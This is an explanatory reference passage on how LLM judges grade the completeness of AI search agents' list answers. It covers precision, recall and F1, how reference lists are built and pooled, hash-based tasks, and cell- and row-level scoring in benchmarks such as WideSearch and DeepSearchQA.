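# Grading the completeness of AI agents' answers with LLM judges that search the web and quote evidence

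## What the judge is asked to measure

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. It calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes a final answer. Agents that look things up can do most of their work with two tools, which Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, call search and fetch. Search takes a query and returns a list of relevant web pages. Fetch takes a page's address and returns the page's text.

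Many requests to such agents have a single right answer, but the right answer to a completeness task is the full set of items that meet a stated condition. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. An item is one entry in the agent's answer that a reader could judge right or wrong, such as the name of a trial, a row of a table or a single fact. The sets can be long. In *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the correct answer to one task is a 533-row table of Taylor Swift's concerts since 2010.

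Language models do badly on such questions from memory, which is why people give these questions to agents that can search. In *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 out of 100 on list questions unaided and 84.7 when its input included the Wikipedia page that holds the answer. But an agent that searches can list things that don't belong or stop before it has found everything, and it usually can't confirm that nothing is left to find.

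### Precision, recall and F1

The two failures need separate numbers. Suppose a task has 50 correct items and agent A returns 40 items, of which 30 are correct. Agent A has included 10 wrong items and missed 20 correct ones. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, which is 30/40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of all correct items that the agent returned, which is 30/50, or 0.60.

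F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for agent A is 0.67. The ordinary average would be too easy to exploit. An agent that listed 1,000 entries, including all fifty correct ones, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Its ordinary average would be 0.525, not far below agent A's 0.675, but its F1 would be 0.095.

The arithmetic is simple once someone knows which of agent A's items are correct, but it is hard to find that out for every task and every agent, 40 items at a time.

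### Why a language model does the judging

The cheapest method is to compare strings and count an item as correct if it matches an entry on a list of right answers character for character. This fails when the agent writes a name differently. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that "FBI", "F.B.I." and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same organisation. Looser pattern-matching rules cause the opposite error, because a rule that looks for "Georgia" will accept the American state when the question meant the country. Exact comparison is even less reliable when the whole answer is a list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran note that if a list has "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", a different order and one invented entry, it is scored as entirely wrong, however many of its entries are right.

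Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested automatic methods for grading short single answers. They labelled 1,288 answers by hand and correlated several methods' scores with their own verdicts. Exact comparison, which can reject a correct number because a percent sign follows it, reached an average correlation of 0.22. A measure of shared words reached 0.40, and the best of three language models acting as judge reached 0.85. For one of the eight answering models, they couldn't compute a correlation for exact comparison because none of its answers in the sample matched.

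Human graders can overlook formatting differences such as a percent sign, but they are slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one machine-written biography of 110 to 155 words, because even a text that short contains 26 to 41 separate facts. At that price, checking the 6,500 biographies they later scored would have cost $26,000. Completeness tasks take even more work. Wong and colleagues' annotators needed an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages to work out the answer to one task. Checking someone else's table is presumably quicker than building one, though perhaps not by much if each row needs its own source page. The grading also has to be repeated for every new version of the agent.

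So a second language model, which this reference calls the judge, grades the system's output. It ignores differences in spelling as a person would, at a small fraction of the cost, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Those mistakes are either false acceptances, where the judge marks a wrong item as correct, or false rejections, where it marks a correct item as wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 27 of agent A's 30 correct items and 2 of its 10 wrong ones, making three false rejections and two false acceptances. Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, here 27/30 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong items that it rejects, here 8/10 = 0.80. The judge accepts 29 of the 40 items, so the measured precision is 29/40 = 0.725. This is close to the true 0.75 even though five verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

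In these terms, exact string comparison has perfect specificity and poor sensitivity. In *Inside-Out* (2025), it accepted 669 model answers to one type of question. A judge accepted 2,887 more, and people who checked 135 of these found 129 correct. So exact comparison found at most about one in five of the correct answers.

### Three jobs for a judge

"LLM judge" covers at least three different procedures, and they don't all feed the same score.

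| Job | What the judge compares | Feeds precision | Feeds recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The agent's items with a reference list | Yes | Yes |
| Checking by web search | One item with pages the judge finds | Yes | Not by itself |
| Checking against supplied text | The agent's items with a fixed set of texts | Yes, from answer to text | Yes, from text to answer |

Matching requires a reference list, the set of correct items against which recall is computed. The judge can check whether each of agent A's 40 entries is on the list, which gives the precision, or whether agent A returned each of the list's 50 entries, which gives the recall. Gupta and colleagues have their judge report both by marking every expected item true or false and listing the surplus answers. *VibeSearchBench* (2026) gets both from a single pass. For each reference fact that the answer covers, its judge records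 which returned facts helped cover it. Any returned fact that didn't help cover a reference fact counts against precision. None of this matching uses the web, so a correct item that is missing from the reference list counts as an error by the agent.

A search-equipped judge, which can query the web or open pages before giving a verdict, doesn't need a list to decide whether an item is right. The judge in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) searches the web for evidence on one fact at a time, then rules on whether it is true. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compares judges working from memory with the same judges reading retrieved passages, on four sets of factual questions. Retrieval raised accuracy in every combination of judge and question set, by 3 to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was for a small model, which went from 44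 to 88 percent.

Checking the entries an agent returned cannot measure recall. However good the search, verdicts on agent A's 40 entries contain no information about the twenty correct items it never returned. Some judge prompts state this limit explicitly, such as the one in *AJ-Bench* (2026) for checking a single table row, which tells the judge to ignore completeness. Web checking can measure recall only indirectly, by pooling the accepted items from several systems into one reference list and computing each system's recall against it. Any wrongly accepted item then becomes part of that list.

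In the third job, the judge works from texts chosen beforehand instead of the open web. What it measures depends on the direction of the comparison, and *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) separates the two directions most clearly. The paper asks a model for everything it can state about an entity and compares the result with a collection made up of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to twenty web documents. For precision, the judge takes each of the model's statements, reads the ten most relevant passages from the collection, and decides whether they support it. For recall, the judge takes each fact from the collection and decides whether the model's statements as a whole contain it. The two scores can differ widely. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7 percent and a recall of 8.9 percent, which means that most of what it stated was supported but it covered few of the facts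 in the collection.

This kind of recall counts only facts found in the collection. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that twenty documents hold 55 percent of the information in fifty, and 41 percent of that in two hundred, so a model could state many true facts that do not count towards its recall. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, accept this limit. They score an answer by the share of the relevant statements in a set of texts that it covers, and assume that the set contains all the key information. They argue that nobody can draw up a definitive list of the facts an open-ended answer should include. A completeness task is better suited to measuring recall, because its condition determines what belongs in the answer, even if nobody has yet written out the whole list.

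### From factual precision to complete lists

Judges of this type came out of research on factual errors in long texts, where precision came first. FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a knowledge source, for which they used Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported.

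Human labelers gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 42.5 percent, ChatGPT's 58.3 percent and those of the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5 percent. Min and colleagues then automated the checking and found that the results again depended on evidence. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it gave a score of 82.1 percent, almost double the human figure. When it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages, the score fell to 47.6 percent, and most of its remaining errors were facts it wrongly accepted. A much smaller model, combined with a second statistical check, judged individual facts less accurately, but its overall score was closer to the human one for two of the three systems because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancelled out.

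FActScore does not measure recall, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only the prompts that a model answers, and a model that writes fewer, safer facts scores higher. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. The measure is still used, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of it.

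In 2024 the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) moved the checking to Google search, and the accompanying score gained a recall term. Dejl and colleagues give that term as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported facts in the response and K is a number fixed in advance. According to *HalluLens* (2025), K reflects the length of answer that people prefer. If K is 64, a response with 48 supported facts has a recall of 0.75, regardless of which facts they are. The term rewards a response for including enough supported facts but doesn't identify what is missing, which is the purpose of a completeness task.

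By 2023, some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) already had several correct answers per question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran list two of these, QAMPARI and RoMQA, among the forerunners of their own benchmark. Benchmarks that test whether search agents can collect large, complete sets from the web followed in 2025, with WideSearch in August and *DeepWideSearch* (2025) in October. *DeepWideSearch* also requires several steps of reasoning, and agents at the time succeeded on an average of 2.39 percent of its tasks. DeepSearchQA followed in January 2026. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) tests the same ability in Korean, using sets of 8 to 40 members, each chosen so that an official source defines its limits. ListQA, from October 2026, has 9,045 questions with shorter lists of three to ten elements. When the correct set is written down, a judge can calculate recall by counting, without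 guessing how long the full list should be.

### One pass through the pipeline

A full grading system does these jobs in sequence. Systems differ in which steps they include (ListQA's judge never searches, for example), but one pass over agent A's answer shows what each step is for.

The first step is to build a reference list. Suppose the task's builders have found 48 of the 50 correct items and don't know about the other two. The judge then compares agent A's 40 entries with the list, allowing for differences in wording, and finds that 28 match. If grading stopped here, agent A would get a precision of 28/40 = 0.70 and a recall of 28/48 = 0.58.

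For each of the twelve remaining entries, the judge searches the web, opens the pages that look relevant and reads them to see whether the entry meets the task's condition. If the task concerns trials that began in 2024, the judge needs a page that gives the start date. It then supports its verdict with verbatim evidence, a passage copied word for word from a source. Verbatim evidence is useful because an ordinary program can check whether the passage occurs in the source. This check is needed because judges sometimes cite text that isn't there. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark on professional ethics, has its judge cite a fragment of the graded answer for each violation it reports, and 85 of 1,343 cited fragments did not occur in the answer.

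Once the quotation is in place, the judge accepts or rejects each entry. Here it accepts two of the twelve, both of which the builders had missed, and rejects the other ten. The two new items are added to the reference list, which now has 50 entries. The scoring program then counts 30 accepted items out of 40 returned and 30 out of 50 on the list, which gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67.

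## Where the list of correct answers comes from

Agent A's recall of 0.60 is its 30 correct items divided by a total of 50. The total is harder to establish than the number of items returned, because it should include correct items that no search has found. Every recall score therefore depends on a compiled list or on an estimate of how long the full list would be. Benchmark builders write the list by hand, have an agent write it, merge the findings of several systems, or label a few answers and estimate the total.

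### Lists that people write

For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues had expert annotators write 900 prompts in 17 fields, each with an answer. Some prompts have a single answer, and the others need a set, such as every country with a population between one and two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data for 2023.

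Because that prompt names the source and the year, anyone can download the World Bank's figures and filter them, and the answer won't change as populations do. For this reason, every DeepSearchQA prompt either fixes a date or refers to a static source. The method suits sets that an institution already tabulates. It is much harder to apply to a set like all the labour strikes that unions announced in one week. It also fails if the source disappears or its owner revises it, so people need to review the lists periodically.

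Three reviewers then researched each prompt without seeing the original answer. When a reviewer's answer differed, the team decided whether the list was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the prompt was ambiguous, and threw out the ambiguous prompts. If the author and the three reviewers each independently missed a given item one time in five, all four would miss it about one time in 600. But people who use the same search engines and read the same pages tend to miss the same things, so the true rate is probably much higher.

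The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels any answer that isn't on the list "excessive". Excessive answers lower precision under the formula in NVIDIA's guide to running the benchmark, *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*. If 50 items are correct but the annotators found only 48, an agent that returns all 50 gets a precision of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98.

The loss is larger under the benchmark's stricter scoring, which sorts responses into four categories:

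| Category | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | Exactly the items on the list |
| Fully incorrect | No item on the list |
| Partially correct | Some of the list but not all of it |
| Correct with extraneous answers | The whole list and at least one other item |

The agent that found all 50 items falls in the bottom row, while an agent that stopped at the 48 listed items is graded fully correct. Gupta and colleagues interpret the bottom row as hedging or a failure to stop, as when an agent adds Pluto to a list of the planets. That is probably the usual explanation, but an agent that found correct items the annotators missed would fall there too.

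In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent was fully correct on 66.1 percent of prompts, with an F1 of 81.9. Another 10.3 percent of its responses included every correct answer plus extra ones. GPT-5 Pro was fully correct on 65.2 percent of prompts, with an F1 of 79.0.

Scores have risen since. In August, the DeepSearchQA leaderboard (2026) from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, listed Claude Opus 5 as fully correct on 77.0 percent of 745 questions. Claude Opus 5 could read search excerpts but couldn't open full pages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was still the judge. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931, and a similar site, LLM Reference, lists Kimi K3 at an F1 of 95.0 in July. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, did not disclose which judge it used, so these numbers may not be comparable with each other or with the January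 ones.

Errors in the lists matter more when scores are this high. An agent with an F1 of 95 has five points left to gain. If the typical list omitted 2 of every 50 correct items, an agent that returned every correct item would lose two of those points.

### Lists that an agent writes

Writing lists by hand is slow, so *Ko-WideSearch* uses an agent instead of annotators. The agent starts from something that defines a set, such as a league season or an election, writes a question about its members, and searches the Korean web until it has a full table. The finished benchmark has 228 tables with 4,262 rows.

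Each table must pass three automatic checks. First, a model without web access tries to reproduce the table from memory, and the pipeline rejects the table if the model recovers half the cells. Next, a second agent, from a different model family than the builder, compiles the set from the question alone, and its set must agree with the builder's at an F1 of at least 0.7. Finally, an agent looks up every attribute again, and the pipeline drops any column where agreement falls below 0.6.

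A list can pass the completeness check with nearly half its items missing. Suppose 50 items exist, the builder finds 27 of them and the second agent finds all 50. The agreement is 2 × 27 / (27 + 50), or 0.70, which is enough to pass. Most of the lists can't be that incomplete, because Claude Opus 4.7 later scored an average F1 of 94.6 on membership, and even a perfect agent would score only about 70 against a list with 27 of the 50 items.

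The check can't catch an omission that both agents share. If an item appears only on a page that the search engine ranks low, both agents may miss it, and the incomplete list will pass because they agree. Using two model families makes the agents' reasoning less alike but doesn't change what the search engine returns. High scores from the graded agents don't rule out such omissions, since those agents also searched the Korean web and could have missed the same page. A native speaker reviewed a sample of tables for completeness and accuracy, but there was no formal study of agreement between annotators.

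The checks also affect which questions survive. In the hardest tier, 30 of the 45 tables are about sports seasons, because a season's results are the easiest large grid to build reliably. An automatic pipeline tends to end up with sets that somebody has already listed in one place, and those are also the sets whose reference lists are least likely to be incomplete.

### Partial labels and an estimated total

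No official list exists of the papers on a research topic. One substitute is a published paper's reference list, but *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation: Deep Research Helps, and Human Citation Lists Are Not a Ground Truth* (2026) rejects such lists as a ground truth. It reports recall against a fixed list, but also a relevance score from a judge that compares each retrieved paper's title and abstract with those of the paper whose references the search is meant to recover.

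*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's set of tests for research agents, has no full list of correct answers for most of its paper searches. Its PaperFindingBench has 333 queries. For 91 of them the right answer is known, because the query either refers to one particular paper or sets conditions, such as venue, year and citations, that a short program can check exhaustively. The other 242 describe what a paper should be about, and nobody knows how many papers qualify.

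Each of those 242 queries has a small, sometimes empty, set of papers known to be good and a weighted set of relevance criteria. A language model wrote the criteria, and people who checked them for a fifth of the queries found little to change. The agent must attach a passage to every paper it returns, either from the paper itself or from a paper that cites it, and the judge decides from that passage whether the paper meets the criteria. The judge never sees the full text because Bragg and colleagues didn't want the score to depend on how well it reads long documents. As a result, an agent that finds the right paper may get no credit if it quotes the wrong paragraph.

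Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that this gives precision but not recall. To estimate the total number of correct answers, which recall requires, they run several versions of their own search agent, PaperFinder, with a very lenient threshold, merge the results, and multiply the size of the merged set by a factor between 2 and 10. Smaller sets get a larger factor because they are less reliable.

Estimated recall depends heavily on the factor. Suppose 50 papers qualify, the lenient runs find 15 of them, and agent A finds 30. With a factor of 4, the estimated total is 60 and agent A's recall is 0.50. With a factor of 2, the estimated total is 30 and its recall is 1.0 if it ranked its correct papers first. Ranking matters because only the first k papers count, where k is the estimated total. This limit keeps recall from exceeding 1.

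Every agent is scored against the same estimate of the number of relevant papers for a given query, so an estimate that is too high still ranks the agents in roughly the right order. But it can't show that an agent finds, say, half the relevant literature. SAFE's fixed target number of facts has the same weakness, though PaperFindingBench adjusts its target to the query. An estimate that is too low is worse, because all agents that find more papers than the estimate get the same maximum score.

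### Pooled lists

The remaining method is to pool the answers of the systems under test. It comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, and in particular from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. The TREC collections were too large for anyone to read in full, so assessors judged only the top-ranked documents from each participating system and treated everything else as irrelevant. A pooled reference list is built the same way, using the items in agents' answers instead of documents.

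A pool can also draw on search engines instead of competing agents. For each of its 1,111 queries, *ScholarQuest* (2026) generates ten rewordings, retrieves the top ten results for each from sources that include Google Search and Semantic Scholar, and has several language models score the papers from 0 to 2. Only papers that score 2 go on the list. The procedure then looks for more papers starting from the strongest ones, and stops when it has followed up all of these, the list has 500 papers, or the models have scored 10,000. Because of the last two limits, the lists for the broadest topics can be incomplete. Human annotators gave the same score as the models to 84.2 percent of 450 sampled papers.

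Whatever the pool is made from, recall measures an agent's share of what the pool's contributors found, and that is always at least as high as its share of what exists. Suppose all the systems together find only 40 of the 50 correct items, and agent A's 30 are among them. Its recall reads 30/40 = 0.75, not 0.60. In general

measured recall = true recall × (number of correct items that exist ÷ number in the pool)

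as long as the pool contains everything the agent got right and no wrong items. Here the multiplier is 50/40, or 1.25. It is the same for every system that contributed, so if one system truly found twice as many items as another, the scores still show that.

This protection doesn't extend to F1, because the gap in the pool raises measured recall but doesn't change precision. If agent B returns 25 items, all correct, its true precision is 1.0 and its true recall is 0.50, so its true F1 is 0.67, the same as agent A's. Scoring against the pool of 40 raises agent A's F1 to 0.75 and agent B's to 0.77. Agent B, the more cautious agent, now scores higher because raising recall helps F1 most when recall is lower than precision.

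The larger problem is scoring a system tested after the pool is fixed. Agent C returns 38 items, all correct. Thirty are in the pool, and the other eight are among the ten that no earlier system found. Agent C's scores depend on how the graders treat those eight.

| Treatment of the eight new items | C's precision | C's recall | A's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
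| Leave them out of the scoring | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Check them and add them to the pool | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Counting the new items as wrong is the TREC convention and takes the least work, but it penalises agent C for finding more items, which the task was meant to reward. Leaving them out removes the penalty but still gives agent C no credit for finding eight more items than agent A. The bottom row, which adds the accepted items to the list, is closest to the truth. However, it lowers agent A's recall from 0.75 to 0.63 although agent A hasn't changed, so someone has to rescore every earlier system whenever the pool grows, and old published scores stop being comparable with new ones. It also depends on the judge being right about the new items, since each false acceptance lengthens the list used to score every agent.

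Bragg and colleagues measured how much a system's score drops when its answers are left out of the pool. The systems wrote long answers to research questions rather than lists. A judge extracted the key points from ten systems' answers, grouped the similar ones, and scored each system on how many of the pooled points its answer covered. Bragg and colleagues then rebuilt the pool five times, each time leaving out one of five strong systems and rescoring it. Three of the five lost 2.5 points on average, and the other two lost less than a point, which was not statistically significant. When only four systems contributed to the pool, the average loss was five points. More contributors make a pool fairer, but some bias remained with ten, and the researchers say they don't yet know why it affects some systems and not others.

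### Two vendors, two pools

Companies that sell "find everything" search services also report pooled recall, and two of them have published very different figures for the same products. Each company chose its own queries and its own pool.

Parallel's *FindAll API* page reports a test from November 2025 with 40 queries about entities such as companies and people. The reference list combined all the correct matches from the products in the comparison. Recall was 52.5 percent for the mid-priced version of FindAll, 61.3 percent for the most expensive version, and 19.2 percent for a rival service from Exa.

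NewsCatcher tested its own product, CatchAll, against Exa's Websets and Parallel on 35 queries about news events, such as one asking for all the labour strikes announced between 1 and 7 December 2025. Its pool held 3,755 events. CatchAll had a recall of 86.8 percent, Websets 16.9 percent and Parallel 3.9 percent.

| Product | Recall in Parallel's test | Recall in NewsCatcher's test |
|---|---|---|
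| Parallel FindAll | 30.3% to 61.3%, by version | 3.9% |
| Exa Websets | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| NewsCatcher CatchAll | Not in the test | 86.8% |

NewsCatcher's own counts show how much of this is due to the pool. CatchAll found 3,261 of the 3,755 events, Exa 635, OpenAI's Deep Research 98 and Parallel 85. Without CatchAll, the pool would have held between 635 events (the number Exa found) and 818 (the sum of the three rivals' finds). With the same answers, Exa's recall would then have been between 78 and 100 percent instead of 17 percent, and Parallel's between 10 and 13 percent.

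The presence of one prolific contributor explains why everyone else's recall is so low in NewsCatcher's test, but not why Exa beats Parallel there and loses to it in the other test. That reversal more likely comes from the queries. A service that looks for companies meeting several conditions may be poor at collecting a week's news. The two tests also used different judges and perhaps different settings, so readers can't determine the cause from the published figures.

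NewsCatcher acknowledges the main limitation, that the pool lacks events nobody found, and argues that this affects all the products equally. That is true of the ratio between two products' recalls, but not of F1, which is NewsCatcher's headline measure. NewsCatcher also couldn't retrieve the text behind 40 to 70 percent of its competitors' results and counted them all as correct. This was meant to be generous, but it makes the competitors' precision hard to interpret and may have put unchecked events into the pool.

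By November 2026, Parallel (2026) said that its site had no current benchmark for FindAll. It cited a later NewsCatcher test as the only independent benchmark it knew of. In that test of 32 queries, Exa reached 19.6 percent and FindAll's mid-priced version reached 5.5 percent. The test is independent of Parallel and Exa, but NewsCatcher competes with both.

### Replacing the list with a hash

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that better lists won't solve the problem. On an open-ended task, the relevant facts are scattered over many sites, and there is no clear point at which the search is finished. Annotators and agents both face these difficulties, so the annotators' lists will almost certainly have gaps. An agent that reports a true fact missing from the list then looks as if it made the fact up, and an agent gets the best possible score by leaving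 out the same facts the annotators did.

One example is the question of whether the virtual singer KAF has ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which of her shows has the most episodes. One annotator found no show, and another found a short series. A more thorough search later found several series with many more episodes.

The logic is sound, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. *PaperScout* (2026) gives some idea of the scale. It tests an agent for finding research papers on two sets of questions. Because the reference lists are incomplete, it also has three language models rate every retrieved paper for relevance from 0 to 3. The agent's F1 fell from 0.441 on one set to 0.134 on the other, while its average rating fell only from 2.58 to 2.47. If the judges are roughly right, the agent retrieved similarly relevant papers both times, and the second set's lists left out most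 of the relevant ones. Relevance is a looser standard than meeting a stated condition, so some of the difference in F1 may come from the agent's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, a benchmark called VERITAS, uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length. A tiny change in the text produces an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. A VERITAS task gives a hash and requests the 2012 Taylor Swift song whose title produces it, instead of requesting all her songs from that year. The agent can't find the song by putting the hash into a search engine, as it could with an ordinary extra condition such as "a collaboration with another artist", so it has to collect candidate songs and compute the hash of each. Checking the answer takes one comparison and needs no judge.

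They also work out how much of the set an agent must cover. If k targets lie at random among N items and the agent examines them one at a time, it finds the last target on average at position

(N + 1) × k / (k + 1)

An agent that checks 50 items in random order must examine 25.5 of them on average to find a single target, and 40.8 to find all the targets when there are four. If the agent can examine only T of N items, it finds all k targets with a probability of roughly (T/N)^k. An agent that covers half the set therefore succeeds about half the time with one target and about one time in sixteen with four.

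Wu and colleagues tested nine models on tasks at three levels of difficulty, allowing four attempts per task. GPT-5 solved 47.5 percent of the medium tasks, 32.7 percent of the hard ones and 20.0 percent of the extra-hard ones. Four of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that success falls consistently from medium to hard to extra hard. The levels differ in the type of work they require as well as in size. A medium task combines seven separate searches, while a hard one requires opening each item to extract a detail, so the scores reflect more than how much of a set an agent can cover.

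When a single target is drawn at random, the success rate over many tasks estimates recall, which is the best argument for the method. An agent that reliably finds 30 of 50 items will have the target among them 60 percent of the time. But the target must be an item the task's builders already know. If they know only 40 of the 50, and the agent's 30 are among those, it succeeds 75 percent of the time, the same inflated figure that a pool of 40 produces. The hash removes the penalty for finding items the builders missed, but the agent still gets no credit for them.

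Checking candidates against a hash also removes several difficulties of completeness tasks. Precision no longer matters, because a wrong candidate takes one extra computation to rule out and never appears in the answer. The agent doesn't have to decide whether a borderline item qualifies. It also doesn't have to judge when to stop, because there is only one target and the agent knows it has finished when a hash matches. Wu and colleagues name judging when to stop as one of the two abilities that completeness tasks should test.

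The hash also reintroduces the weakness of exact string comparison. If an agent finds "Safe & Sound", one of the 2012 songs, but writes it as "Safe and Sound", it will compute a different hash and move on to the next candidate.

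## How returned items are matched and counted

A judge with a reference list can accept "Safe and Sound" for "Safe & Sound", which a hash comparison can't, but the benchmark's builders must then decide how much other variation to accept. A grading program parses the agent's answer, aligns its columns and names with the reference list, merges duplicates, pairs each entry with a reference item, checks whether the two are equivalent, and counts the matches to get a result such as 30 correct out of 40.

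### Reading the answer

Each of WideSearch's 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, requires a single Markdown table with specified columns. Wong and colleagues give the whole answer zero if their program can't parse the table or if its columns don't correspond to those of the reference table. They had also planned to test "deep research" services, but these often returned long reports with several tables, so they tested the web-browsing modes of ordinary assistants instead.

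An agent can lose a lot of credit because of how it formats its answer. In *Ko-WideSearch*, the model Solar-Open-2-preview returned a scorable table on only 62.7 percent of tasks. It often searched extensively but then wrote up its findings as prose or a numbered list. ListQA gives no credit for facts outside the expected list structure. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe an answer about three undefeated basketball teams that gave the teams' final results in a sentence after the list, and so got no credit for those results.

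### Aligning rows and comparing cells

Each WideSearch table has a primary key, a column or combination of columns that identifies each row, such as the date in the table of Taylor Swift's concerts. The judge, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the agent's keys and the reference keys together and maps each of the agent's keys to the reference key with the same meaning, if there is one. The program then replaces the agent's keys with the matching reference keys and joins the rows whose keys are identical. The judge aligns column names in the same way, which is why EvalScope, an open-source evaluation tool that includes WideSearch, doesn't offer a rules-only version.

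A mistake in the key lowers the score more than a mistake elsewhere. If an agent gives a wrong date for one concert and the program can't join the row, all five of its cells count as wrong and all five cells of the reference row count as missing. A wrong venue affects only one cell. The judge's mistakes are also serious at this step. If it maps a wrong date to a reference date, the program compares the reference date with itself, and no later check will catch the error.

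The task's builders choose in advance how to compare the other columns. The program can require identical text, allow a small numerical difference, recognise a date in another format, or normalise a link before comparing it. It sends the remaining columns, such as translated names and descriptions, to the judge, which returns 1 or 0 for each cell. In the concert table, tour names and countries must match exactly, but city and venue names need only refer to the same place. If the reference has "United States" and the agent writes "USA", the exact rule rejects that cell in every American row.

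### Counting cells, rows and tables

WideSearch counts correct answers by cell, by row and by whole table. Precision and recall can be calculated for either cells or rows. In the formulas that *A-MapReduce* (2026) gives for its own tests on WideSearch, a row counts as correct only if every cell in it is right. The strictest measure, the success rate, is the share of tasks on which the whole table is right, with nothing missing or extra. Wong and colleagues call their cell-level score "item F1", but *Ko-WideSearch* uses that name for whether the agent found the right set of keys, so "cell F1" is a clearer name for the cell-level score.

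OpenRouter, which runs WideSearch to compare search engines, has published a graded answer that shows how much these measures can differ. The task was to list the abortion clinics around Fresno, California, in a table with five columns. The reference table has six clinics. The agent found three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

| What counts as correct | Correct | Returned | In the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
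|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic that belongs on the list | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A cell | 14 | 15 | 30 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| A complete row | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The table as a whole fails. These numbers all describe the same answer, so a published "WideSearch score" means little unless readers know which level it refers to.

To check the benchmark's grading program against human graders, Wong and colleagues had experts mark which cells were correct in 200 answers from commercial systems, one per task. The program agreed with the experts on 97.8 to 98.3 percent of cells, depending on which of four models acted as judge. Agreement on whole tables could be much lower, since one wrong verdict among hundreds of cells can change a table's result.

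Even for cells, the figure probably overstates how closely the judge agrees with human graders. It appears to cover all the columns, including those the program grades by fixed rules, so agreement on the free-text cells alone may be lower. Wong and colleagues had also revised any task on which the automatic and human scores for a commercial system's answer were less than 95 percent similar, so the later check used tasks already adjusted until the two kinds of grading agreed.

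### Complete tables and partial credit

In 2025 the best system completed about 5 percent of the tables. It used OpenAI's o3, with a main agent handing parts of the task to other agents. Ten people who each did two tasks alone, with any tools they liked, completed 20 percent. Wong and colleagues reported 7 percent for the best system in the version of the paper they published at a 2026 conference.

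| System | Complete tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with several agents, 2025 | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| One person alone, 2025 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 21.0% | Not reported | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 22.0% | Not reported | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 20.2% | Not reported | 68.2% |

The 2026 scores come from OpenRouter and use each model's best search configuration. The models could read only search excerpts, so agents that open full pages would probably do better. LLM Stats lists another model, Kimi K2.6, at 80.8 percent. This is presumably also cell F1, since no system here completes close to that share of tables.

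The best models now match a person working alone on both measures, although the people did only 20 of the tasks. These models still fail about four tables in five. The tables are large, averaging about 940 cells for the English tasks and 2,000 for the Chinese ones, and a single wrong cell fails a table. Wong and colleagues also gave Kimi K2, an earlier model, 128 attempts at each task. Its best attempts had an average cell F1 of nearly 80 percent, but it got fewer than 20 percent of the tables entirely right in any attempt.

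All-or-nothing scores can also rank systems differently from F1. Suppose one agent gets two of ten tables entirely right and returns nothing readable for the other eight, while another gets a cell F1 of 0.95 on all ten. The first agent has a higher success rate (20 percent versus zero) but a lower average cell F1 (0.20 versus 0.95). Claude Opus 5's results look like a mild case of this. Its cell F1 is almost 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it gets nearly as many tables entirely right.

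In *Ko-WideSearch*, Solar-Open-2-preview had a higher success rate than GPT-5.4-mini (9.7 percent of tables versus 5.7 percent) but a lower row F1 (24.4 versus 33.3), because it got a few short tables entirely right and did badly on the rest. Success rate is the right measure for a user who can't use a table with any errors in it. Row or cell F1 is more informative for comparing agents because it also rises when an agent improves on tables that still fail.

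### Pairing entries by word overlap

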